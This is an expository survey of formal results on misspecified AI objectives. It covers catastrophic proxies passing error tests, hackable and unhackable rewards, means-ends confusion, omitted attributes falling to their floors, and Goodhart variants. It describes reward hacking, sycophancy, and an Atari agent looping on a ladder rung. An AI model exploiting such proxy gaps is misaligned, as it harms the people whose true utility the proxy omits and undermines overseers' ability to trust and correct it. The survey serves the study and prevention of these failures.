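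In the finite model, training guarantees that the proxy differs from true utility in at most a fraction β of the N states. If people don't value all states equally and value none at 1, the top of the scale, a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee exactly when β is at least 1/N. One such proxy copies the true utilities but gives the worst state a score of 1, so any optimiser of it ends up in that state. Ruling out this proxy requires β to be below 1/N, which means the proxy must match true utility in every state.

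The example is a railway junction where an agent sets two switches as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight on. One unnecessary turn causes a delay, and two turns cause a crash. The probabilities below are for a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal chances.

| | True utility | Proxy objective | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.259 | 0.007 |
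| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.250 | 0.035 | 0.000 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.704 | 0.993 |
| *Expected true utility* | | | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Three of the four scores are exactly right, but the ideal loss still approaches 0.9, the largest possible at this junction. An inspector could check all four states, but the number of states doubles with each added switch, so 20 switches have 1,048,576 states. If the proxy is wrong about one of them, a random check of 1,000 states has about a 0.1% chance of finding the error.

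States that people value as perfect give some protection. Suppose people valued both trains going straight at 1 instead of 0.9. A proxy that is wrong only about the crash would then give the crash and this perfect state the same top value, and the Boltzmann optimiser in the table would end with half its probability on each. To make every optimiser end at the crash, the proxy must also undervalue the perfect state, so it must be wrong about two of the four states. In general, if people assign at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β is at least (P + 1)/N, where P is the number of perfect states. With 50 perfect states among 1,000, the threshold is 5.1%.

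This protection is weaker than it looks. The tie at the junction doesn't count as catastrophic under the definition, even though it causes a crash half the time. The theorem also relies on the model's assumption that no proxy can score a state above 1. Without that limit, a proxy could give the crash a 2, and one error would again be enough.

### A thin spike at the worst state

Most real quantities vary continuously, and designers usually tolerate small errors. In the second model of Cross and colleagues, a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and true utility and the proxy are continuous functions that each reach both 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if its error at a state drawn from some probability density has a chance below β of being larger than α. Some catastrophic proxy passes for any true utility function, however small α and β are.

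The proof constructs an example. Suppose the state is a number x between 0 and 1, the true utility is U = x, and the test draws states uniformly, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01.

1. Copy U, but raise every value below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower every value above 0.95 to 0.95. No error so far exceeds 0.05.
2. At the worst state, x = 0, add a spike that rises to 1 and is 0.003 wide.
3. Add a dip to 0 somewhere else, say 0.006 wide around x = 0.5. The dip is there only because every function in the model must use the whole scale.

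Large errors occur on at most 0.009 of the line, so the proxy passes the test. Its highest score is at x = 0, where true utility is 0. The first step also removes the protection that perfect states gave in the finite model, because the tolerance lets the proxy score them all slightly too low and still pass.

This spike is over 300 times as steep as U. If the proxy could be no steeper than U, an error would have to spread to neighbouring states, and the test would be more likely to detect it. With states on a line, as here, no error could exceed 0.12, and the uniform bound would limit the ideal loss to 0.24. The argument fails when states have many dimensions. In ten dimensions, the largest ball that fits inside the cube fills only about 0.25% of its volume. A proxy no steeper than U could overrate a worst state at the centre by the full length of the scale and still have large errors in well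 under 1% of cases.

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. They describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Calculating a probability of catastrophe would require a prior distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They suggest a prior that favours simple functions, since there is evidence that machine learning does, but note that the choice of reference computer used to define simplicity can make any given function as likely or unlikely as one wants. The theorems therefore rule out inferring a small loss from a low error rate alone, but they don't show that systems which pass such tests are usually dangerous.

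### Proxies that can never mislead

These theorems describe where a machine ends up when its optimisation power is unlimited. Training may stop before that point, so a designer might want the stronger assurance that no improvement on the proxy ever makes people worse off. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this property. For a given environment and set of policies, two reward functions are hackable if they rank any two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may rank two policies equally when one is better for people, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

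Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If one set of rooms has a higher proxy score than another, it contains at least one more rewarded room, and the other set can at most make up the difference with the kitchen, so its true value is never higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rounds off the true values can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, counting them equally is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (2.5 in total) above the kitchen alone.

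Even the safe proxy for the attic and bedroom can give a worse robot a higher score once robots can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 10% of the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy score of 0.1 and a true value of 0.1, while one that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. When all policies are considered, including those that randomise, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. This follows from treating each reward function as an arrow in the space of move frequencies, as in the geometry behind STARC. If two arrows point in different directions, some small step goes forward along one and backward along the other. With true weights (2,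 1) and proxy weights (1, 2), lowering x by 1 and raising y by 1 increases the proxy by 1 and reduces true utility by 1. Such a step is possible from any policy with room to move in every direction.

The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies. It applies to any set that contains some policy along with every policy sufficiently close to it. The policies whose return is within some margin of the best form such a set, as do nearly deterministic policies.

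For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor treats them all as equal, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. Such a proxy can be found by gradually turning the true reward's arrow until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. Unhackability is easier to achieve for smaller sets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that its repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the best one for the proxy and a reference policy. If the machine's final policy beats the reference policy on the proxy, people are no worse off than under the reference policy. The result does not cover policies that the machine passes through during training.

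Almost every proxy is hackable, but hackability doesn't measure harm. A proxy that is within e of true utility everywhere is usually hackable too, yet none of its reversals can lower true utility by more than 2e. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest a version that counts only reversals larger than some margin. They also point out that the definition treats both directions of reversal alike. A policy with a low proxy score and an enormous true value makes a proxy hackable, but it is no danger if training would never find it. In their example, a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

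### Errors where the data are thin

Designers often fit a proxy to data on how good past actions were, then judge it by its average error on similar data. Suppose a triage program can send a patient to a nurse, which has a true value of 0.5, or send the patient home, which has a true value of 0. In the data, staff sent only 1% of patients home. The fitted proxy correctly scores the nurse option at 0.5 but scores sending patients home at 0.6. Its mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.6² = 0.0036, so its root mean square error is only 0.06. But the program chooses the option with the higher score, so it sends everyone home, and people lose 0.5 per patient.

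Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, relate such losses to how well the data cover the possible actions. To calculate their coverage coefficient C, they consider the actions that some candidate proxy could rank first in each situation, divide one by the probability of the action that is rarest in the data, and average the results over situations. The error on the rare action can be as large as √(C × MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error. For the triage program, C is 1/0.01 = 100 and the largest possible error is √0.36 = 0.6, which is exactly the error on sending patients home.

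They prove bounds in both directions. The upper bound applies when one of the candidate proxies gets the differences between actions right. A machine that picks the action with the highest fitted score then has an ideal loss of at most 2√(C − 1) times the typical error. This error is measured after subtracting the average error in each situation. If C is 100 and the typical error is 0.01, the loss is at most about 0.2.

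The lower bound, of order √(C × MSE), applies when no candidate is exactly right and the MSE is that of the best one. In half the situations constructed for the proof, a common and a rare action differ slightly in true value. Which action is better varies between situations in a way that no candidate can express. The number of situations grows with the amount of data, so the designer can never learn the better action in all of them. Whatever learning method the designer uses, some true reward in the construction leads to an expected loss of at least √(C × MSE)/48, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. With rewards between 0 and 1, C = 100 and an MSE of 0.0001, √(C × MSE) is 0.1, ten times the typical error. At these values the proof guarantees an expected loss of at least 0.018.

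This does not conflict with the uniform bound. The largest error of the best candidate in the construction is √(2C × MSE), or 0.14 in the example, so the loss is of the same order as the largest error. Poor coverage is harmful because it allows the largest error to be much bigger than the average one. For the same reason, a proxy that scores well on past behaviour may do badly once a machine chooses actions that people rarely took.

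Coverage is not the only reason why average error can mislead. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which the proxy with the smaller error picks the wrong action every time. In medical terms, it resembles a hospital that gives its better drug mostly to its sicker patients:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Share of these patients who get drug A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for mild cases | 0.875 | 0.75 | 25% |
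| Value for severe cases | 0.125 | 0 | 75% |

Mild and severe cases are equally common, and drug A is better by 0.125 for both. One candidate proxy gives each drug its average value in the data, 0.3125 for A and 0.5625 for B. Its mean squared error is 0.105, and it always ranks B first. The other candidate gives A 0.125 and B 0, so it always ranks A first. It has the right difference between the drugs, but its mean squared error is 0.281 because it leaves out how ill the patients are. If the proxy is chosen by its fit to the data, more data make the wrong choice more certain. With 100 independently drawn patients, the chance that the proxy with the right difference fits better is below 0.02%.

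The remedy in this case is to fit the differences in reward between actions in the same situation, because the severity of the illness cancels. This works on the same data if some patients' records cover both drugs. But fitting the rewards themselves can lead to smaller losses when the data rarely contain the comparisons that matter and the model can represent the true rewards. Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on choosing among a language model's replies, with three reward models supplying the true scores. With 512 scored replies per prompt, fitting differences reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% for the three reward models.

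### Treating means as ends

Designers also fit proxies to people's choices, and a choice can reflect what someone expects to happen later as well as what they enjoy now. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may only want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing what people value for itself with what they value for its results can do a lot of harm.

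Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. Success leads to the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there the machine can stay or move on to the terminal state, which has a large reward M, and then it returns to the common state. Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step. The best policy always moves on, which earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.97 when ε = 0.01 and M = 100. The worst policy reaches the instrumental state and stays there forever, which earns −1.

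The value of a state is the total reward the best policy collects from that state onward, relative to the policy's long-run average reward. In this example, if the common state has value 0, the instrumental state has a value of about 97 and the terminal state about 99. The instrumental state is unpleasant in itself but valuable as a means. A proxy has a means-ends confusion of degree β if it equals (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, up to scale and an added constant.

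| | True reward | Proxy, β = 2% | Proxy, β = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental state | −1 | 0.96 | 1.94 |
| Terminal state | 100 | 99.98 | 99.97 |
| *Average when always moving on* | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| *Average when staying at the instrumental state* | −1 | 0.96 | 1.94 |

The machine behaves exactly as people want at 2%, but at 3% it stays at the instrumental state forever and people get the worst possible return. The terminal state still has by far the highest proxy reward, but the machine can visit it only about once in a hundred steps, while it can collect the small reward for the means at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the minimum degree of confusion, the return is −1 once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

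Rewarding progress is not harmful in itself. The delivery robot's shaped reward did so safely because the robot lost the credit for a state when it left that state. The proxy here instead gives credit for the state's value again at every step.

The uniform bound also holds in this example, but it gives no useful guarantee. After the best shift, the 3% proxy is within about 1.5 of the true reward in every state, which is small compared with a reward of 100. For average rewards, the bound is 2e per step, or about 3, but the best and worst averages differ by only 1.97. For the bound to be useful, the error has to be small compared with the differences that the machine's choices can make, and those can be much smaller than the largest reward.

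Common methods of learning from human choices can produce far more than 3% confusion. They ask people to compare short clips of behaviour and assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. Suppose people also consider how promising the final state is. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is a β of 100%. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the machine then gets the worst return whenever M exceeds about 1.01.

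The proof covers only this small example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. They identify two features that make an environment sensitive to this confusion: the machine can't often revisit high-reward states, and it can easily revisit some states that are valuable only as means. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might work in such an environment. If its proxy rewards each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion, the therapist gets more reward by repeating short exercises than by curing the patient, who would then leave. They also cite a 2018 study of Atari games in which an agent with a learned reward played Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

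## What happens when the objective omits or misweighs something people value?

Many proxies fail by leaving out something people value, usually because nobody can measure it well. Economists first studied the effect on human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a homeowner who can measure whether her builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. An hour on either task takes the builder the same effort, so if he gets even a small bonus for punctuality, he spends all his time on it. On a fixed wage he has no reason to favour either task, and he doesn't mind working a certain number of hours without extra pay, so he will divide those hours as the homeowner asks. If the job is worthless to her without the unmeasured work, a fixed wage is better than any bonus proportional to punctuality, even when the builder is indifferent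 to risk. The same reasoning explains why a school might not pay its teachers by test scores.

A machine that maximises a proxy is like a builder who is paid only for what earns a bonus. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models what such a machine does to the things its objective omits. Neth builds on this model, as do Cross and colleagues.

### Attributes that share one budget

In this model, a state s of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, that measure the things people care about. A state is feasible if its cost C(s) is at most zero and no attribute is below its floor. True utility and cost are continuous and rise strictly with every attribute, so raising an attribute makes people better off but uses up budget, and lowering one frees budget for the others.

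The designer's proxy also rises with every attribute it contains, but it contains fewer than L of them. The machine changes the world gradually, along a path of feasible states, until its proxy score approaches the highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path, so their results hold for any optimisation method that produces such a path.

Their example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are difficult, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The table follows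 one possible path, with invented starting values and minimums of zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

On this path, the machine passes through the best possible state and keeps going because the proxy score there is only 10. In their own simulation, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes they included in the proxy.

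### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Diversity and well-being both end at zero in the table, and this is no accident. The model's first theorem is that if the machine's path settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof takes four steps:

1. Imagine that the machine has settled at a state where some omitted attribute is still above its floor.
2. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy score stays the same, and the cost falls below the limit.
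3. Because cost is continuous, some attribute in the proxy can now rise slightly without taking the cost over the limit.
4. This raises the proxy score, so the machine had not reached the highest score after all, which contradicts the assumption about where its path leads.

The second step assumes that cost rises with every attribute, so it doesn't cover cases where an omitted attribute helps to produce a measured one. For example, if rested drivers deliver more parcels, a machine that maximises deliveries will leave them some rest. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for the measured task is higher when work on one task makes the other easier, because the bonus no longer draws effort away from the unmeasured task.

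The proof does not use true utility. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that people don't value, which designers chose only because it used to correlate with something people do value. If people care only about x and the machine maximises only y, x falls to its minimum, however strongly the two were correlated before.

The theorem does not imply that anyone is worse off. In one of Neth's examples, the omitted attribute takes so many resources to provide, and is worth so little, that the best feasible state for people contains none of it, and the machine reaches that state.

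### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem concerns how bad the result can get. Let u be any level of true utility. Optimisation is u-costly if true utility ends up no higher than u on every path along which the proxy score tends to its highest attainable value. (If the score only comes close to that value again and again, true utility must keep returning to u or below.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two statements are equivalent:

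- For every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every attribute k that it omits, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly if the floor of k is below B.

A compact set is closed and bounded. Continuity already makes this set closed, so the first statement requires only that it be bounded, meaning that if any attribute keeps rising or falling, the state must eventually either exceed the budget or become worse than u. The second statement, unlike the first, depends on the floors, because it guarantees a loss only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

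The second statement follows from the first. Compactness ensures that the feasible states giving people at least u in true utility have a maximum proxy score, P. If attribute k can fall a little further from a state that scores P, the machine can trade some of it for a measured attribute and score more than P. Every feasible state with a score above P gives people less than u, so once the machine's score rises above P and stays there, true utility stays below u.

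Neth's example shows the role of the floor. The machine maximises happiness x but ignores beauty y, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. In the table, the machine gives up beauty for happiness while keeping 2ˣ + 2ʸ at 20.

| Beauty y | Happiness x (proxy) | True utility | Gain for people who started at (3, 3) | Gain for people who started at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 | 0.58 | 2.58 |
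| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 | −0.83 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | −6.68 | −4.68 |

Neth sets both floors at zero, so his machine stops in the fourth row. The last two rows are possible only with a lower floor for beauty. As y falls from 0 to −5, happiness rises by 0.07 units and people lose almost 5 units of utility. With a floor of −100, happiness would rise by less than 0.01 more, and true utility would be about −96. The loss has no limit because each further cut in beauty still raises the machine's score slightly, while people lose more and more utility for each unit of happiness added.

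In some worlds the trade never makes people worse off. Neth gives a second example in which x + y can be at most 5 and true utility is x + 2y. A machine that maximises y gives up one unit of x for each extra unit of y. People value y twice as much as x, so they gain from every such trade, and the set in the theorem is unbounded. But not every proxy in that world is safe. If the machine maximised x instead, and y could fall to −100, true utility would end at −95.

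Diminishing returns are usually enough to bound the set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility people gain per unit of budget spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). The set is compact if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute; if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero; and if each extra unit of an attribute costs at least some fixed positive amount. These assumptions are fairly ordinary in economics, so the low floor is the more demanding part of the theorem.

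### Neth's objections and his balance conditions

Neth objects that the theorem is too weak to explain actual harm, because it describes what would happen if an attribute could fall low enough, and the attribute may not be able to. People who started at (2, 2) come out 0.25 ahead only because beauty cannot fall below zero. Many real attributes have such a floor. A clinic, for example, cannot hold fewer than zero unhurried consultations.

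His second objection is that compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If no state is worth less than some number m, then every feasible state is worth at least m. The set of feasible states is unbounded, and so not compact, because lowering an attribute keeps a state feasible. But a proxy can still go wrong when utility has a lower limit. Neth passes the utility from his example through the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps every value between 0 and 1 and ranks all states as before. The machine still ends in a corner. The best state is now worth 0.9987, the state (3, 3) is worth 0.9975 and the machine's choice is worth 0.9859. People who started at (3, 3) still lose, but by 0.012 on the new scale.

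Neth proposes two conditions that avoid both problems. **Minimal Balance** holds if, in every feasible state that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. The machine's final state has all omitted attributes at their floors, so it is not one of the best states and the ideal loss is positive. **Actual Balance** holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and today's state is better than every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor. The machine's final state is then worse than today's, so the status-quo loss is also positive.

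In the example with floors of zero, Minimal Balance holds wherever people start, because the best state has y ≈ 3.32. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, because no state with y = 0 has a utility above 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

| Condition | What follows if the machine fully optimises the proxy | What the condition requires of true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | True utility ends below any chosen level, if an omitted attribute's floor is low enough | A numerical scale, up to the choice of unit and zero point |
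| Minimal Balance | Positive ideal loss | Only which feasible states are best |
| Actual Balance | Positive status-quo loss | Only a ranking of states, which may be incomplete |

Neth illustrates Actual Balance with a university department that maximises its number of publications. This may improve its research at first, even if each paper becomes a little less significant. But if publishing wholly insignificant papers, however many, would leave the department worse off than it is now, maximising the count will eventually harm it. He defends the condition by suggesting that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and that things are often the way they are for a reason.

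When the proxy omits a single attribute, Actual Balance is close to assuming the conclusion it is used to prove. But people can judge whether it holds without writing down a utility function, by asking whether they would give up all of the omitted attribute for the best combination of other attributes that the same resources could produce. Neither balance condition determines how large the loss is or how soon it occurs. Neth acknowledges that his results concern the long run and that a proxy can improve people's lives for some time before it harms them.

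### Every attribute counted, but at the wrong rate

A designer might respond by including everything people care about in the objective. To analyse what this would guarantee, Cross and colleagues define a tradeoff proxy as a continuous function that strictly increases with every attribute in true utility. Such a proxy can differ from true utility only in how it trades attributes off against each other.

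Their theorem uses the Pareto frontier, which is the set of feasible states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. When the feasible attribute values are bounded, there exists a tradeoff proxy that eventually brings expected true utility to η or below, for every optimiser and starting distribution, if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

A tradeoff proxy must have its highest value on the frontier, because anywhere else the machine could raise one attribute without lowering another. Conversely, every frontier state maximizes some tradeoff proxy. No feasible state is at least as good as the frontier state on every attribute and better on one, so there is a curved surface that touches the feasible set only at that state, and raising attributes always crosses this surface in the same direction. A proxy that is constant along the surface and higher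 beyond it has its highest feasible value at the frontier state.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a restaurant. An AI agent buys the ingredients and prepares the meals, and its objective counts both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer but better meals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that meals m and satisfaction q each run from 0 to 10, that m² + q² is at most 100, and that people value a state at m + q. The best state is then worth about 14.1 to them. One tradeoff proxy is m + q³/1000, which rises with satisfaction, but only slightly over the first few points. Raising q from 0 to 3 would add 0.03 to the proxy but lower m by almost 0.5, so the agent serves as many meals as it can with no satisfaction at all. This state is worth 10 to people, the same as if the objective had left satisfaction out. No tradeoff proxy can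 lead to a worse state in this restaurant, because every state on its frontier is worth at least 10.

The agreement between the two cases holds generally. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a machine that maximises an incomplete proxy uses its whole budget, so it also ends on the frontier. If the feasible set is bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads to the same state. Naming every attribute therefore doesn't improve the worst case unless the designer also limits how far the exchange rates can be wrong.

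Moderate weighting errors can still be much less harmful than omissions. The next table uses the happiness and beauty example again, where neither can fall below zero and the proxy is a weighted sum of the two.

| Weight of beauty in the proxy | Happiness | Beauty | True utility | Ideal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the correct weight) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0 |
| 40% | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 0.06 |
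| 25% | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 1.47 |
| 5% or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.40 |

If the proxy halves the weight of beauty, people lose 0.42, about a sixth of what they lose if it ignores beauty. But a weight of 5% has the same effect as no weight. The loss grows gradually here because the frontier is curved. Where the frontier is straight, as in the earlier example of two goods bought from one budget, a small error in the weights can move the machine from one end to the other.

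Cross and colleagues also find that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state for some true utility function only if the feasible set contains a state from which a move to any other feasible state raises one attribute and lowers another. A suitably tilted rhombus has such states at its corners. The restaurant example has none, since a state with no satisfaction and fewer meals is worse than the one the agent chose. Cross and colleagues describe feasible sets with such states as possible but not very natural. They consider sets in which no tradeoff proxy does any harm equally unnatural, such as one where every attribute can reach its maximum at the same time.

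These guarantees no longer hold if the proxy rewards something people dislike. In a three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, a small reward for an unpleasant state on the way to the goal keeps the machine in that state forever.

### Omitted and overweighted qualities in AI output

Real evaluations of AI systems omit some qualities that people value and misweigh others. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to an AI agent evaluated in this way. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among the qualities of its output, with diminishing returns to each. If the evaluation gives a quality weight r and people give it weight w, the agent acts as if its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ is the evaluation's share of influence on the agent's behaviour. If the evaluation omits the quality, r is zero and the effective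 weight is (1 − λ)w.

For example, suppose people give accuracy, pleasantness and lasting usefulness a weight of 1 each. The evaluation gives accuracy 0.5 and pleasantness 1.5, omits usefulness, and has a λ of 0.5. The effective weights are then 0.75, 1.25 and 0.5. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 23.7% of its effort into accuracy, 65.8% into pleasantness and 10.5% into usefulness. People would want a third for each, and the agent's split loses them about 6% of the attainable value.

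Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into the omitted qualities than people would choose, provided that both the agent and people would give every quality some effort. Usefulness stays above zero here because the agent's behaviour still partly reflects people's own weights, but it falls to zero as λ approaches 1. They use the model to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Human raters find it hard to distinguish a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, so the reward model fitted to their ratings gives too much weight to pleasing the user. They explain needlessly long answers in the same way.

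They also state that every quality the evaluation overweights gets too much effort. This does not follow when total effort is fixed, because overweighted qualities compete for it. If the evaluation in the example gave pleasantness a weight of 3 and accuracy a weight of 1.2, accuracy would be overweighted but would get only 22% of the effort.

The number of omitted qualities may grow as agents gain tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that a fixed share of tool pairs add another, such as whether the agent correctly passes one tool's output to the other. If each tool and each pair adds exactly one, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would then cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. How much people lose depends on how much the uncovered qualities matter to them,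 which the count doesn't measure.

### Holding attributes fixed and revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several changes to their model prevent the harm. For these proofs, they keep the compactness condition and also assume that utility is concave and cost is convex, which roughly means that returns don't increase.

The simplest change is to stop the machine from altering the attributes its proxy omits. The proxy is true utility with those attributes set at their present levels, so it equals true utility in every state the machine can then reach, and any increase in the proxy is an equal increase in true utility. However, the increase may be zero. The recommender system that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) has already used its whole budget, so it cannot raise revenue or engagement while diversity and well-being stay fixed. If it started at (1, 1, 6, 6), it could raise revenue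 and engagement to 3.74 each, and true utility would rise from 14 to 19.5.

Another approach is to let people revise the proxy, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. If the machine can behave as badly as the model allows, this guarantees no better result than switching it off immediately, because it could raise a measured attribute by a tiny amount while cutting an omitted one enormously. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which never changes an attribute by more than its proxy score requires. It still cuts omitted attributes, but it uses all the resources this frees to raise the measured ones.

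They prove that, for an efficient machine, a proxy is locally safe if every attribute it includes has a strictly higher sensitivity than every attribute it omits. Within some region around the present state, any state the machine can efficiently reach with a higher proxy score then also has higher true utility. For example, if happiness is 1 and beauty is 4.17, a unit of budget is worth nine times as much when spent on happiness, so a machine that maximises happiness alone will at first make people better off.

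The proxy is reliable only within that region, so the machine must stay inside it between reviews. People gain in every interval if the machine's greatest speed multiplied by the time between reviews is small enough to keep it inside the region. In the example, suppose people review the machine daily and it can raise happiness by 3.2 a day. Happiness reaches 4.2 before anyone can react, and true utility falls from 5.17 to 4.90. If the machine is ten times slower, utility rises to 5.45 on the first day and to about 6.64 after a week, when people can stop the machine very near the best state. Further improvement is no longer guaranteed once the most sensitive omitted attribute matters as much per unit of budget as the attributes in the proxy.

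Combining the two approaches removes even this restriction. At each review, the designer puts the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the machine holds all the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to a state that is best for people. In the recommender example, the first round can trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises true utility from 16 to 18. The second round can trade well-being for engagement in the same way, which raises true utility to its maximum of 20.

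Neth replies that these remedies require people to measure the very attributes they used a proxy to avoid measuring. Any attribute may at some point have to go into the proxy, so people must be able to measure every attribute. To find the sensitivities, they must also know how true utility responds to each one. To hold an unmeasured attribute fixed, the machine would have to detect changes in something nobody can measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves expect that limiting a machine's effects on a large and unknown set of attributes will remain difficult.

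Neth's own suggestion needs less information. People would run the machine on the best proxy they have, stop it when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, and the machine must let them switch it off. This method may never reach the best state, and it may not improve on the starting point if the proxy is harmful from the beginning. It can also be hard to tell whether the machine is making things worse, because harm may take years to appear and a decline may have some other cause, such as a natural disaster.

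## How does human loss change as a machine optimises harder?

Warnings about flawed objectives often cite Goodhart's law, which is usually worded: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and the law grew out of a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that more computing power could amplify a small ambiguity in safety instructions.

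The law does not hold for every flawed proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimising harder cannot hurt if the proxy differs from true utility only by a constant. In other cases, the effect depends on how the proxy's errors relate to true utility. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four variants of the law: regressional (the proxy differs from the goal by some error), extremal (their relationship changes at extreme values), causal (the proxy does not cause the goal, so raising the proxy does not raise the goal) and adversarial (other people game the proxy).

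### True utility plus an independent error

Suppose each option's proxy score is M = U + X, where X is an error. Across the options, U and X are independent and normally distributed, with averages of zero and variances a and b. Among options with a score of m, the probability density of true utility u is proportional to

exp(−u²/2a) × exp(−(m − u)²/2b).

Multiplying this out gives another normal curve, centred at m × a/(a + b). If the variances are equal, U and X have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of the score on average, and a score of 4 implies an expected true utility of 2.

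Harder selection still helps, because each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true utility on average. With variances of 1, the top 1% of options by proxy score have an average true utility of 1.88, and the top 0.01% have 2.80. Choosing by true utility would give 2.67 and 3.96. The ideal loss therefore grows from about 0.8 to 1.2, but people's gain also grows, as it did for the machine that could move anywhere on a disc.

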